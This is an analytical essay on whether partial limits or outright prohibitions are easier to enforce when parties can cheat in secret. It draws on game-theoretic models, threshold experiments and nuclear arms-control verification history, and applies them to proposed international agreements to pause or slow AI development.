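# Enforcing partial limits when the limited activity can continue in secret

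## Limits, prohibitions and hidden continuation

Governments or companies can agree to restrain an activity through a partial limit, which allows it up to a stated level above zero, or a prohibition, which sets the permitted level at zero. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, was a partial limit that allowed each country to deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers). The Mine Ban Treaty of 1999 prohibits anti-personnel mines. *The Foundations of Arms Control* (Daase and Kuhn, 2025), a course text from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, treats the elimination of a weapon as a numerical limit "set at zero".

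Some advocates of arms control and AI treaties think a complete ban is easier to enforce than a reduction. The argument seems strongest where a party can continue an activity beyond what it agreed to while appearing to comply (covert continuation).

Whether a rule counts as a limit or a prohibition depends partly on how one defines the category. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It was a prohibition on that class of missile but a partial limit on missiles in general, since both countries kept their longer-range missiles and those on ships and aircraft.

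### Two rules and one inspector

Suppose two neighbouring countries each own several hundred rocket launchers, and an inspector from one travels through the other. If launchers are banned, finding one proves a breach, but if the host may keep 100, the inspector has to find 101, be sure that none was moved overnight and counted twice, and be able to respond if the host claims that six of them are wrecks awaiting scrap. Indirect evidence is also harder to interpret, because crews in training or a busy spare-parts factory could be supporting the 100 launchers the host may lawfully keep in working order.

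A launcher found under a ban is stronger evidence of a violation than one found under a limit of 100, but a ban does not obviously make launchers easier to find. To confirm compliance with a ban, an inspector needs confidence that no barn in the country holds a launcher, and with a limit of 100, that no barn holds one beyond the hundred she has counted. Either way she has to search places where the host has declared nothing, and she cannot infer from fifty empty barns what is in the fifty-first.

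The economist Thomas Schelling drew a similar contrast for restraint in war, in passages from *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints. Allowing "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and under what circumstances that "no gas" avoids. He made the same point about nuclear weapons, since it is hard to explain why a rule that allows ten does not allow eleven.

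Schelling's explanation is that enemies in the middle of a war cannot exchange long drafts, so each has to guess which rule the other will observe, and they are likely to settle on a line that both can recognise. This is a good reason to expect prohibitions to be easier to agree on, but a weaker reason to expect them to be easier to police against secret breaches, since an army under gas attack knows about it at once. Schelling's conspicuous lines also include some that are not total prohibitions. In the Korean War, the United States bombed heavily up to the Yalu River but not across it, and the river was recognisable enough to serve as a limit.

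### The temptation to cheat

A country can sign either rule sincerely and still have reason to break it. Game theorists call this situation a prisoners' dilemma, in which two parties each choose between restraint and the restricted activity, and neither can bind the other. From highest to lowest, the payoffs are T for cheating while the other side complies, C for mutual compliance, R for an open race, and S for complying while the other side cheats. The figures below show one country's payoffs and come from Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development by two countries.

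| | The rival complies | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country complies | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| This country advances | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

Advancing has a higher payoff than complying, whether the rival complies (3.2 against 2.5) or not (1.0 against 0.6). If both countries reason this way, each gets 1.0, although each could have had 2.5 if both had complied.

To calculate the payoffs, Gan assumes that each country values survival at 1 and sole control of the technology at a further 4, and that the two share control equally if both pause or both race. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything of value is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. If both comply with the pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race openly, each gets 0.6 × (1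 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. If only one cheats, it gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, and the country that pauses gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The dilemma depends only on how the payoffs rank, but that ranking could change if racing were dangerous enough, because a country might then prefer to pause even while its rival advanced.

In Gan's example of the dilemma, two countries agree to stop their own capability research completely, so the temptation to cheat exists under a prohibition too. The dilemma also gives each side only two choices, so it does not represent how far a cheater exceeds the agreed level. It therefore cannot show whether limits or prohibitions are easier to enforce. Any difference has to come from the size of the payoffs, or from what the parties can observe about each other and do in response.

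The example also shows why restraint can be a public good, a benefit that reaches everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it, and that one party can enjoy without leaving less for others. When one of Gan's countries pauses, the chance of catastrophe falls from 40 to 20 percent for both, and the country that kept advancing enjoys the lower risk without giving anything up. Similarly, the ozone layer shields even countries that went on making the chemicals that damage it. Free-riding means enjoying the benefit of others' restraint without doing one's own share.

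Fear can lead a country to cheat, just as greed can. Because S is lower than R, a country that suspects its rival of cheating does better to cheat too, even if it would have been content with mutual restraint. Daase and Kuhn say this fear arises because states can never be certain of one another's intentions.

### Agreements without a police force

Within a country, courts and police can punish whoever breaks a contract. A state under attack has no world police to phone, which Daase and Kuhn call the "9-1-1 problem". An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to join and keep it without any higher authority. Schelling interpreted the absence of gas warfare in the Second World War this way. All the European participants had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical agents in war, but he did not think the signatures explained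 their behaviour. The protocol gave them a rule they could keep if they chose, and each side's ability to retaliate with gas gave the other a reason to keep it.

Gan gives two conditions for an agreement to be self-enforcing. First, for a country that has joined, complying must be worth at least as much as advancing in secret and risking getting caught. Second, joining must be better than the open race even after the country pays its share of the monitoring. With the figures above, no country would pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, the difference between C and R. An agreement can meet both conditions and still fail, because two countries that each expect the other to race will race.

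The chance of detecting a secret violation depends on verification, which means collecting and judging evidence on whether the parties comply. The usual tools in arms control are satellites, seismic sensors, on-site inspections and exchanges of data. Daase and Kuhn caution that even a very intrusive system cannot give complete certainty, though it can make secret violation more expensive.

### Staying out, walking out and cheating

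Refusing to join an agreement and cheating after joining it both deprive other parties of restraint they had hoped for, but only cheating deceives them. In Gan's game, a refusal leads straight to the open race, where each side gets 1.0. A secret advance gives the cheater the payoff T, which is 3.2, and leaves the compliant country with 0.6, but only if the compliant country does not find out in time to respond. If it does, it will restart its own programme, since 1.0 is better than 0.6, and the cheater's payoff will also fall to 1.0.

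This need not hold in agreements with many members. If most countries would rather keep protecting the ozone layer than stop in protest, a country that stays out of the agreement can openly benefit without contributing.

Members can also leave an agreement openly. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had made a major war on NATO's eastern flank seem more likely. The treaty is a prohibition, but it did not lose these members through a failure to detect cheating. A party can also stay in an agreement and violate it openly. The other members then have to decide how to respond, but they do not have to detect the violation. A count of failed agreements that combines open withdrawals, open violations and secret cheating will not show whether limits or prohibitions hold up better against secret cheating.

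### How deep the cut is, and whether the line lies at zero

Comparisons of limits with prohibitions often change both the depth of the cut and whether the agreed level is zero. The depth of a cut is the difference between what a country would own without an agreement and the agreed level. If a country would own 1,000 launchers, a limit of 900 is a cut of 100, a limit of 10 is a cut of 990, and a prohibition is a cut of 1,000. The limit of 900 therefore differs from the prohibition in both ways. A country that gives up more will usually have more to regain by cheating, whether or not the agreed level is zero.

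Comparing the limit of 10 with the prohibition isolates the effect of setting the limit at zero. Both require nearly the same sacrifice, so the remaining difference is the inspector's problem in the barn, which is whether an unlawful launcher could be passed off as a lawful one. A prohibition can also be shallow. If a country would never have owned more than five launchers, it gives up little by having none, and its perfect record under the ban is poor evidence that bans are easy to enforce.

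A total prohibition may not stop all of the activity either. If inspectors cannot detect activity below a certain size, the prohibition constrains only activity above that size. The forum post *Is a pause enforceable* suggests that this may be true of AI, and that every policy may have a breakdown point, a training-run size below which nobody can enforce the rule.

### The claim

The general claim being tested is that partial limits are harder to enforce than prohibitions, especially when a party can keep exceeding the limit in secret. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it* says that bans on nuclear and chemical weapons have been far easier to enforce than rules on how many or what kind a country may have, but offers this as an intuition and gives no cases.

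In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, David Krueger asks which rule would be easier to monitor and enforce once adopted, leaving aside the politics of adopting it. He argues that if AI development continues in authorised directions, the chips and the factories that make them remain, and some chips can go missing. The parties must also agree on which computations count as authorised. A country that abandons the agreement already owns the machines it needs, so the others might have months, or only days, to react.

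But Krueger uses "stopping" to mean a treaty that dismantles the supply chain for AI chips, and the argument is persuasive largely because of that dismantling. A violator would have to rebuild the supply chain, which would probably give the other parties years to respond. A ban on new training that left every data centre running would also set the limit at zero, but it would not give them those years. Krueger partly grants this, and counts a rule that permits existing models but forbids further training as a form of stopping, but doubts that it goes far enough. So an assessment of an agreement has to consider whether it removes the capacity for violations, as well as how much it cuts and where it sets the limit.

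A commenter on the same essay objects that safety rules keep AI development in the hands of visible commercial companies, whereas a pause would leave it to rogue actors or to others working in secret. If that is right, a prohibition leaves inspectors with less evidence to find, even though each piece is more telling.

Which of these arguments holds in a particular case depends on four factors. The first is how much a party gains by exceeding the agreed limit. The second is the chance that the others detect the violation while it still matters. The third is the burden of inspection, which takes money and reveals a country's secrets to its inspectors, and which parties will not accept if it outweighs the agreement's value to them. The fourth is the response, since evidence deters nobody unless the other side is able and willing to act on it. Replacing a partial limit with a total ban may improve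 one of these factors and worsen another.

The question matters for AI now because leading developers have called for a slower pace but not a halt. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did so in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei's plan includes cooperation with authoritarian states, and according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he acknowledges that verifying their compliance would be difficult.

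## What a party gains by exceeding a limit

Gan's two-choice game does not show whether a stricter rule is more tempting to break, but a model in which each country chooses its level of activity can. Economists use such models to study pollution that crosses borders.

Suppose that n countries each carry on an amount q of some activity every year. A country gains bq − q²/2 from its own activity, so its first units are worth about b each and later units are worth less. Every unit also does harm c to every country, including the one responsible, so each country loses c times the total. (This small c is unrelated to C, the payoff from mutual compliance.)

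Without an agreement, a country expands until the benefit it gets from one more unit no longer exceeds the harm that unit does to it, which happens at q = b − c. It ignores the harm to the other n − 1 countries. If the countries decided together, they would count all of the harm and each stop at b − nc, or at zero if nc is larger than b.

If every country cuts its activity by x, each one loses x²/2 in total. The first unit it gives up was barely worth having, but each further unit was worth more. The other countries' cuts spare it (n − 1)cx of harm, so its net gain from the agreement is (n − 1)cx − x²/2. A country that cheats by returning to b − c while the others comply avoids its own loss and still benefits from their cuts, so it gains x²/2 by cheating.

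If two countries have b = 10 and c = 5, each would choose 5 without an agreement. The best joint choice is zero, so a prohibition requires each to cut by 5.

| Permitted level | Cut (x) | Each country's yearly gain if both comply | Yearly gain from cheating | Months of lost cooperation that cancel a year's cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 9.375 | 3.125 | 4 |
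| 1 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 12.495 | 12.005 | 11.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12 |

The half cut keeps three quarters of the prohibition's gain with a quarter of the temptation to cheat. If the other country discovers the cheating and suspends the agreement, four months without it cancel a year's profit from breaking the half cut, compared with a full year under the prohibition. By this measure, partial limits are easier to keep, contrary to the claim being tested.

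The same is true of a country that exceeds the agreed level by only one unit, hoping nobody notices. That unit is worth 4.5 under the prohibition and 2 under the half cut, because the country has had to give up more valuable uses of the activity under the stricter rule.

In this model, a limit of 0.1 is almost exactly as tempting to break as a prohibition. The prohibition is more tempting to break than the half cut only because it is a deeper cut.

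The example also favours prohibition by assuming the activity is harmful enough that the countries are best off without any of it. If b were 20, each country would choose 15 on its own and the best joint level would be 10. A prohibition would then leave each country 37.5 worse off than no agreement would. Both would want to leave openly, so neither would need a secret programme.

### Good records and shallow treaties

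If agreements to make deep cuts are more tempting to break, governments that expect enforcement problems will tend to sign shallow ones. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, used this point against scholars they called the managerial school, who had observed that states mostly keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. These scholars attributed most violations to vague wording, a lack of administrative capacity, or social and economic upheaval, and recommended help and consultation over sanctions.

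Downs and colleagues accepted that states mostly complied with their treaties but doubted that this showed enforcement was unnecessary. They compared the states to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. A treaty can't be judged by its compliance rate without knowing its depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway.

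In their own model, two countries would each set a tariff of 100 percent without an agreement. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if each side threatens to answer cheating with two periods of high tariffs. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even a threat to abandon the treaty forever cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent. That maximum depends on the payoffs they chose, and in the two-country example above, two sufficiently patient countries could sustain a complete prohibition. But in both models, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit as the cut deepens.

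These historical cases fit the argument fairly well. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement froze American and Soviet intercontinental missile launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. SALT II allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Trade barriers fell much further, and enforcement became stronger as the cuts deepened. Under the old system a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, but the World Trade Organization made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member objected.

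Downs and colleagues concede that the deeper arms treaties of the end of the Cold War may be deep agreements with little enforcement. These include the ban on intermediate-range missiles and the first START treaty, which cut warheads by about 40 percent. But they add that the cuts look deep only by comparison with what the Soviet Union would have built, and the Soviet Union no longer exists. This reply is weaker for the missile ban, which was signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

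Prohibitions can look more effective than they are for the same reason. The Montreal Protocol phased out the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and nearly every country joined. Barrett (1998) argues in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that the benefits were so large relative to the cost that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did. If so, those countries had nothing to gain by cheating. The harder task was to bring in poorer countries and to stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

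### Leaving openly and cheating unseen

With many countries, the temptation to stay out of an agreement also becomes a problem. Suppose ten countries each have b = 10 and c = 1. Each chooses 9 on its own, for a total of 90, and a complete prohibition would again be best for all of them together. Suppose also that any group that signs the agreement chooses the cut that is best for its members.

With three members, each would cut 2 and gain 2. If one left, the other two would cut only 1 each, and the leaver would still gain 2 from their cuts without making any of its own, so it has no reason to leave. With four members, each would cut 3 and gain 4.5, but a member that left would gain 6 from the cuts of the remaining three. The agreement therefore stops growing at three members, and it reduces the total from 90 to 84.

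Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, and Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, get the same three-member result from payoffs of this kind. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had already found that agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. He found this in both models he compared, one of which let countries interact repeatedly.

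In his 1998 paper, Barrett explains why a large agreement can survive when little is at stake. Suppose there are 150 countries, and restraint costs a country 149 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all 150 take part, each gains only 1. If one leaves, the other 149 gain nothing by continuing, so they can credibly threaten to stop. If restraint instead costs 4 and gives every country a benefit of 3, five cooperating countries gain 11 each. If one left, the other four would still gain 8 each by continuing, so a threat to stop would not be credible. In this case, only two countries can sustain full cooperation.

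An agreement can attract more members if it requires less of them. Finus lets members set a weaker target than the one that would be best for them, by giving less weight to the harm they do one another. With a weight of 30 percent in the ten-country example, all ten would join and cut 2 each, for a total of 20, more than three times the reduction under the ambitious three-member agreement. Each country would gain 16 by staying but only 15.3 by leaving, because the other nine would relax their cuts to 1.7 each. The gain of 16 is still well under half of the 40.5 each country would gain from a prohibition that everyone kept.

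Barrett also concludes that a treaty that can deter withdrawal can deter violations, because the worst a member can do by cheating is what it would do if it withdrew. He objects that Downs and colleagues treated the two problems as one, and he considers staying out the real obstacle. But his argument assumes that every country can observe what the others do. In the ten-country agreement, a country that leaves openly gains less than one that stays, since the others respond. A country that stays and secretly returns to its old level gains 18, because the other nine go on cutting 2 each. An agreement that deters open withdrawal can therefore still leave a country better off cheating in secret.

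Making a weak agreement stricter does not solve either problem. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) thought the emission limits in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, were too generous. But he argued that tighter limits would not make a new treaty more effective unless it also enforced participation and compliance.

### Capacity that survives the agreement

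The analysis so far has assumed that a cheater could return to its old level of activity at no cost beyond that of ordinary operation. This is plausible under a partial limit. A country that lawfully runs half its old programme still has trained staff, working equipment and suppliers, and may be able to exceed the limit by adding a night shift. If a prohibition had closed its factories and dispersed its staff, the country would first have to rebuild in secret.

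In the two-country example, a country gains 3.125 a year by breaking the half cut and 12.5 a year by breaking the prohibition. If rebuilding costs more than 9.375, the difference between the two, a country gains less from breaking the prohibition for a single year than from breaking the half cut. If rebuilding costs more than 12.5, breaking the prohibition for a single year is a net loss.

However, the cheater pays for rebuilding only once and gains from the violation every year. If it expects to stay hidden for four years, rebuilding has to cost more than 37.5 before the prohibition becomes less tempting to violate than the half cut. A high rebuilding cost therefore deters a brief violation much better than it deters a programme that can run unnoticed for a decade.

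A total ban has this advantage only if the factories are dismantled. If they are left standing, the ban is very easy to break, and a cut by half is easier to keep. A partial limit can also require its parties to scrap the factories they no longer need, but expanding a small working plant will usually be easier than starting with none. Krueger's case for stopping AI depends on this kind of dismantling.

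### When a small lead wins everything

Another assumption of the quadratic model is that a little cheating brings a little profit, but in a race a small excess may be enough to win. Suppose that the country with the higher level of activity takes a prize worth 50, that two countries at the same level share it equally, and that neither can go above 5. Each gets 25 from the prize whether both comply or both abandon the agreement, so the prize doesn't change what the agreement is worth, but a country that cheats alone gets all 50.

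This adds 25 to the temptation under either rule, so breaking the half cut is now worth 28.125 and breaking the prohibition 37.5. The temptation under the half cut has risen from a quarter of that under the prohibition to three quarters. The half cut also provides three quarters of the prohibition's gain, so under both rules three years of lost cooperation cancel one year of cheating. If the prize is above 50, the half cut needs a longer punishment than the prohibition.

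So a race can remove the partial limit's advantage, measured relative to the agreement's value. The prize tempts a party to cheat under both rules, so the race does not make the prohibition easy to keep. The race also makes small violations far more valuable. An excess of 0.1 over the limit set by the half cut is worth about a quarter of a unit without the prize and more than 25 units with it.

### Harm that begins at a threshold

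In the model so far, every unit does the same harm. But some harms begin abruptly. A fish population can collapse once its numbers fall below a critical level, and debris in orbit can reach a density at which each collision causes further collisions.

In the example of the two countries without the prize, suppose that each suffers an extra loss of 20 if their total activity exceeds 5. The half cut allows a total of exactly 5, so a country that returns to its old level gains 3.125 from cheating but loses 20, and has no reason to cheat. Under the prohibition, a lone cheater can return to its old level of 5 without exceeding the threshold, so it still gains 12.5. If any activity at all triggers the loss instead, cheating on the prohibition leaves the cheater 7.5 worse off. The half cut then triggers the loss even when both countries comply, so a country still gains 3.125 by cheating.

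A threshold therefore gives parties a reason to obey any rule set right at it, because a party that breaks the rule suffers the loss even if its violation stays secret.

Barrett proves a more general version in his 2013 paper. If the countries know where the threshold is, and the catastrophe is bad enough relative to the cost of avoiding it, each does best to contribute its share when the others contribute theirs. They could still all fail to act, since none can avert the catastrophe alone, but a treaty can assure each that the others will do their part. The result still holds if the countries are uncertain how bad the catastrophe would be, but it usually fails if they are uncertain where the threshold is, because a small violation then raises the chance of disaster only a little.

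In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for a common pool, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Each chip in the pool paid every group member €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost money. The students first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding. They then all chose their actual contributions at the same time. The instructions did not mention climate change.

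In the simplest version, the group needed 150 chips, and each member lost €15 if it fell short. A student who gave 15 chips paid €6. A student could save €5 by keeping back five of the expensive chips, but if everyone else gave exactly 15, the group would miss the threshold and that student would lose €15 like everyone else.

Eight of ten groups reached the threshold of 150 chips. In each of the two that fell short, one student gave far less than pledged. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached the threshold. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised wheel picked the number only after everyone had contributed, the average pool fell to 77. When both the loss and the threshold were uncertain, it was 80. All 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold suffered the loss, which had been certain for 16 of them and at least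 80 percent likely for the other four.

Theory predicts that students will keep chips back when the range of possible thresholds is wider than about 16 chips. A student who keeps back one expensive chip saves €1 and gives up €0.05 from the pool, a net saving of €0.95. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range 10 chips wide, and the group was on course to reach the top of it, keeping back one chip raises the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points. The expected cost is €1.50, so the student does better to give the chip. With a range of 20 chips, the expected cost is €0.75, and the student does better to keep it. The saving and the expected cost are equal at a range of 15.8 chips.

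In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), 500 students played the same game with five ranges, all centred on 150.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
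| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With the range of 145 to 155, six groups were not certain to escape, but each still had at least a 30 percent chance. Cooperation collapsed beyond the predicted dividing line, although the change from 145–155 to 140–160 looks minor. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same games, so the new evidence is in the middle three rows.

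The experiments are relevant to secret violations because nobody could respond to a broken pledge before the game ended, so only the threshold deterred cheating. The experiments do not directly compare a limit with a prohibition, but the widest range comes close to testing a very deep cut, since the group could be sure of safety only if every student gave all 20 chips. In most groups, the average proposal fell short of this, and some students said in a questionnaire that they had thought a lower target was more credible.

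Experienced governments might do better than students who play once for a few euros, and they can also inspect and retaliate. But real thresholds are often much less certain than those in the laboratory. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that puts the critical concentration of carbon dioxide for the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that such deep uncertainty makes climate tipping points ineffective for setting goals or prompting action. Even so, experiments reviewed in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggest that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

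## What inspectors can detect and what they can afford to miss

The temptation to break an agreement matters less if the other parties are likely to notice in time. The activity still allowed under a partial limit can provide innocent explanations for a violation, as in the rocket launcher example. It also adds measurement error, and the parties may dispute what counts towards the limit and how much of it there was to start with.

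### How permitted activity hides a violation

Suppose an agreement allows a country 100 units of some activity, and inspectors estimate the actual amount. Their estimates are correct on average, with a standard error of 10 percent, or 10 units, so about two thirds of them fall within 10 units of the truth. If the inspectors challenged every estimate above 100, they would have a 50 percent chance of accusing a country that used exactly its allowance. A false alarm is evidence that points to a violation when none took place. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, the inspectors have to ignore any estimate below about 116, which is 1.645 standard errors above the limit.

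A country that secretly runs 110 units will therefore usually go undetected. It sets off the alarm only if the estimate is more than 6 units too high, which happens about 26 percent of the time. Inspectors have a 90 percent chance of detecting the violation when the excess is about 29 units, or (1.645 + 1.282) × 10. This assumes the error is fixed at 10 units. If the error grew with the actual amount, the excess would have to be about 34 units.

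Under a prohibition there is no lawful activity to measure, but the inspectors' instruments may still pick up traces from nature or from other industries. If this background adds an error of 1 unit, the same calculation gives an excess of about 2.9, so the inspectors can detect a violation a tenth as large.

Most of this advantage comes from the smaller permitted amount. If the background error is present under every rule, and the error in measuring lawful activity is always 10 percent of the limit, the smallest excess that inspectors can detect falls steadily as the limit is lowered.

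| Permitted level | Combined standard error | Excess that inspectors detect 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 | 29 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 15 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

By this measure, a limit of 1 is as easy to check as a prohibition. The table also assumes that inspectors can only estimate the activity. If they can count and label each permitted item, as they sometimes can with missiles, the permitted activity may add little error.

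The inspectors can detect smaller violations if they accept more false alarms. But at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per inspection, a country that always runs exactly 100 units has a 64 percent chance of being falsely accused at least once in 20 inspections. If the parties insist on a rate of 1 percent, the detectable excess rises from 29 units to 36, and the chance of catching an excess of 10 units falls to 9 percent.

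Averaging four independent estimates of the same activity halves the error, so the detectable excess falls to about 15. But averaging reduces only random error, so it can't correct for a scale that always reads 20 percent too heavy, however many measurements are taken.

Inspectors also tend to read evidence near the limit as confirming what they already believed. An estimate of 110 is as likely from a country running 100 units as from one running 120. *The politics of verification*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the same problem with mobile missiles. If the owner moves an agreed number of launchers among many shelters and opens some for satellites to photograph, the same photographs can be taken as evidence of either compliance or cheating.

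### What a single find proves

Under a prohibition, a single find proves a breach, as the launchers illustrated. The calculation leaves out this advantage, which a prohibition has even over a limit of 1, although the table gives both the same detectable excess. It was one reason Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concluded that complete prohibitions would usually be easier to inspect than partial ones.

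Finkelstein thought that a prohibition would still leave some disputes about its scope. A ban on vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons, for instance, leaves open whether a country may make components, do research on missiles or train missile crews. He also considered banning the preparations for a violation, such as equipping a factory or testing a prototype, so that inspectors could find evidence earlier. However, it is hard to identify preparations that have no lawful use.

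American officials had just faced this problem with nuclear testing. The United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1958, and neither had resumed, although no formal moratorium remained in force. Then, in September 1961, the Soviet Union began a series of 30 atmospheric tests in 60 days, according to the National Academies' 1985 chapter *Nuclear Test Bans*. The tests were impossible to miss, but the United States had not noticed the long preparations for them. President Kennedy asked for inspections that would prevent this from happening again, but his government proposed none. Finkelstein attributed this to the difficulty of defining preparations and the extra inspection that a rule on preparations would need.

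### Why small violations matter more near zero

The opposing argument is that inspectors also have to detect much smaller violations as the permitted level approaches zero, because smaller violations become significant, meaning large enough to harm the other parties before they can respond. In 1961 Jerome Wiesner, an engineer and Kennedy's science adviser, drew a curve showing that the amount of inspection needed rose as disarmament went further. While both sides have large arsenals, a cheater has to hide many weapons to gain much, and fairly crude inspection will find that many. Once the arsenals have shrunk, a few hidden weapons may be enough to give the cheater a large advantage.

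Schelling made a similar argument about total disarmament. A handful of hidden bombs would matter little against a country with hundreds, but could give their owner great power over countries with none. He added that disarmed countries would still know how to make weapons, so the advantage might last only until they rearmed.

Ford (2010), a former American arms control official, argues in *Why Not Nuclear Disarmament?* that a small violation matters more under a ban than under a partial limit. If Russia had deployed 1,566 warheads under New START, 16 more than the treaty allowed, the United States might not have been in any serious danger. Sixteen warheads would be more dangerous in a world where nobody else had any, and even one might be significant if its owner could deliver it to a foreign capital. A large country might accept some uncertainty about a few hidden warheads, but a country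 as small as Israel might not. Missile defences, or an ability to rebuild arsenals quickly, would make small violations less dangerous.

Ford applies the Nitze-Baker standard, which he considers the closest thing to an official American test of effective verification. Paul Nitze, an arms negotiator, called verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit. James Baker, as secretary of state, later added that verification should detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate danger. The standard does not require certainty, and Seymour Melman, in an earlier study of inspection for disarmament, likewise called flawless inspection unattainable and unnecessary.

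In *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*, Wiesner argued that a limited measure might need inspections almost as intrusive as those for comprehensive disarmament. The inspections might even work less well, because under a comprehensive agreement the methods for inspecting different weapons can reinforce one another. Countries that had largely disarmed would also have fewer military secrets to protect. This argument is compatible with his later curve, which concerns how much inspection is needed. His earlier point was that a comprehensive agreement might also make more inspection possible.

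He also suggested that each country keep a small nuclear force that could survive an attack, so that a rival with a few secret missiles would gain little. This argument favours a low limit over a prohibition, because the permitted weapons protect their owner against the ones that inspectors miss.

But banning an activity completely need not leave countries defenceless. A ban on producing new material for nuclear bombs, for example, would leave existing bombs in place. SIPRI describes a proposal to accept such a ban if inspectors had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production equal to 10 percent of the American stockpile over ten years. Secret production of 1 percent of the stockpile a year could then go undetected. This might hardly affect the military balance because the stockpiles are so large, but SIPRI calculates that the material would be enough for at least 1,000 weapons a year.

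Harold Brown, a former American defence secretary, warned that no president could easily defend calling that adequate verification. A violation can therefore be politically significant well before it is militarily significant. This may also help explain why Baker wanted inspectors to look for marginal violations.

### Comparing the two

Inspection is good enough when inspectors can reliably detect an excess smaller than the smallest one that matters. Brown used this reasoning to defend SALT II in the Senate. He described a "double bind" in which Soviet cheating would be either too small to matter or large enough to be detected in time. The argument fails if a violation can be large enough to matter and still go undetected.

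In the example, inspectors can detect an excess of 29 units over the limit of 100, or 2.9 units when the activity is prohibited. Either the limit or the prohibition can then be the rule that works.

| Smallest significant excess | Limit of 100 | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| 30 at the limit, 1 at zero | Inspection is good enough | Inspection falls short |
| 20 at the limit, 5 at zero | Inspection falls short | Inspection is good enough |

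The first row resembles nuclear disarmament as Ford describes it, where a violation that would hardly matter among large arsenals could be decisive in a disarmed world. The second row would fit an activity that is useful only above a certain scale. A secret programme of two or three units might achieve nothing, while a country already running 100 could pull ahead by secretly adding 20.

These results depend on how certain the inspectors want to be. SIPRI points out that a government may demand a 90 percent chance of detection, although 30 percent might deter a violator. At 30 percent, the detectable excess falls to about 11 units at the limit and 1.1 at zero. Both rules would pass in the second row, and the prohibition would only just fail in the first. If the inspectors keep the 90 percent standard but allow only 1 percent false alarms, the limit fails in both rows, while the prohibition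 still passes in the second.

Governments also disagree about which violations are significant. SIPRI distinguishes a "substantive" school in American politics, which worried about violations that could change the military balance, from a "legalistic" one, which thought that tolerating small breaches would encourage large ones. Partial limits are much harder to monitor under the legalistic view, because inspectors have to challenge evidence of activity close to the permitted level and will raise more false alarms. A prohibition suits the legalistic view better, although inspectors may still miss small breaches.

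### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

Nuclear testing is a good case for comparison because governments have negotiated both partial limits and a complete ban. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they are relatively easy to detect, but left underground testing legal. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground weapons tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would also prohibit the smallest underground tests, opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force.

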